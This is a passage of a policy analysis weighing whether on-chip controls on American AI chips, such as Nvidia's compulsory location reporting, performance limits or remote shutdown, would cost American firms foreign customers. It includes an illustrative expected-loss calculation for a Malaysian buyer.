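Many other importing countries want both American chips and good relations with Washington. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. Singapore and the United States are both investigating Megaspeed. Malaysia and Singapore are therefore willing to act against diversion under their own laws, but they may still refuse a lock that would let another country switch off machines in their hospitals or banks.

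Nvidia's new requirement raises practical questions for cloud companies in Europe about how Nvidia will verify their chips, according to TecnoAndroid. They may also want to know how long Nvidia keeps their data and whether a competitor could learn how many chips they have. The version 1.1 manual gives a default retention period of 365 days, which operators can change. A contract could deal with most of these ordinary concerns about a supplier's software, but it would be less reassuring about a remote shutdown, since the US government could order Nvidia to break it.

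### Would controls cost American companies customers?

Opponents of on-chip controls argue that foreign customers will buy elsewhere if American chips include such controls. The strength of this argument depends on what the control does.

Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for customers it presumably wants to keep is evidence that the drawbacks of location reporting are tolerable. Nvidia acted under heavy pressure from Congress, though, and some customers may resent the requirement but comply because they can't easily find equally good chips elsewhere. Reporting can also cause political trouble, since the Chinese regulator's complaint covered tracking as well as shutdown. But the most advanced chips can't lawfully go to China anyway, so Nvidia would lose few lawful Chinese sales at the top of its range.

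Partial limits are harder to judge. In December 2025, Huang told reporters that Nvidia couldn't "degrade" the chips it sold to China because "they won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Yet Chinese companies had bought the slower H800 and H20 when they couldn't lawfully get anything better. Huang may be right that they have become choosier as Chinese chips have improved. But he was talking about chips that are slower for every buyer from the start. A chip that slows down only after a failed check would run at full speed for most lawful buyers, so their main worries would be false alarms and who controlled the limit.

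A rough calculation shows how a buyer might compare these risks. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 2,000 chips for $50 million and expects their value to fall evenly to zero over five years. The numbers are invented:

- If the company sees a 2% chance each year of a permanent wrongful shutdown, its expected loss is about $2.4 million, or 5% of the price.
- If it sees the same chance of a permanent limit that removes 30% of the chips' usefulness, its expected loss is about $0.7 million.
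- If the chips only report their location, the company loses no computing power, though it still has to spend staff time on the software and on audits.

If the best foreign alternative were worth 20% less for the same money, the company would still choose the American chips until the yearly risk of a shutdown reached about 9%. American chipmakers could therefore lose few sales to a lock while their chips have a large lead, but many more once competitors catch up. An appeal process that reversed wrongful shutdowns within days would reduce the loss much further, because the calculation assumes the chips never restart.

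A government has to consider more than the average risk, because a dispute with Washington could stop every American AI chip in the country in the same week. That may be very unlikely, but no insurer could replace the lost computing power, and a country might pay much more for chips that nobody abroad can switch off. This is the strongest reason to expect shutdown to drive customers away from American companies.

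Huang's case for exports has a similar weakness. HeadTopics reports his view that selling chips to China makes the country dependent on American technology, while bans push it to develop its own. A visible kill switch would make every buyer aware of that dependence and could also push them to look for alternatives.

Supporters of verification reply that it could let American companies sell more chips abroad. If BIS could check where chips were, it might approve sales to places it now considers too risky, which is the idea behind Burga's certificate. The reply is strongest for location reporting, which gives the government new information and places little burden on the buyer. A partial limit or a shutdown would have to lead to further approvals to make up for the lost trust. That could happen for buyers in high-risk places who would otherwise get no chips, but it is unlikely for a German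 company that already gets its licences.

The additional exports are still only a possibility. BIS extended its licence requirements to more countries eleven days before Nvidia announced the new duty for neoclouds. A foreign cloud company that installs Fleet Intelligence keeps its access to Nvidia's chips but has no guarantee that BIS will approve its next licence faster.
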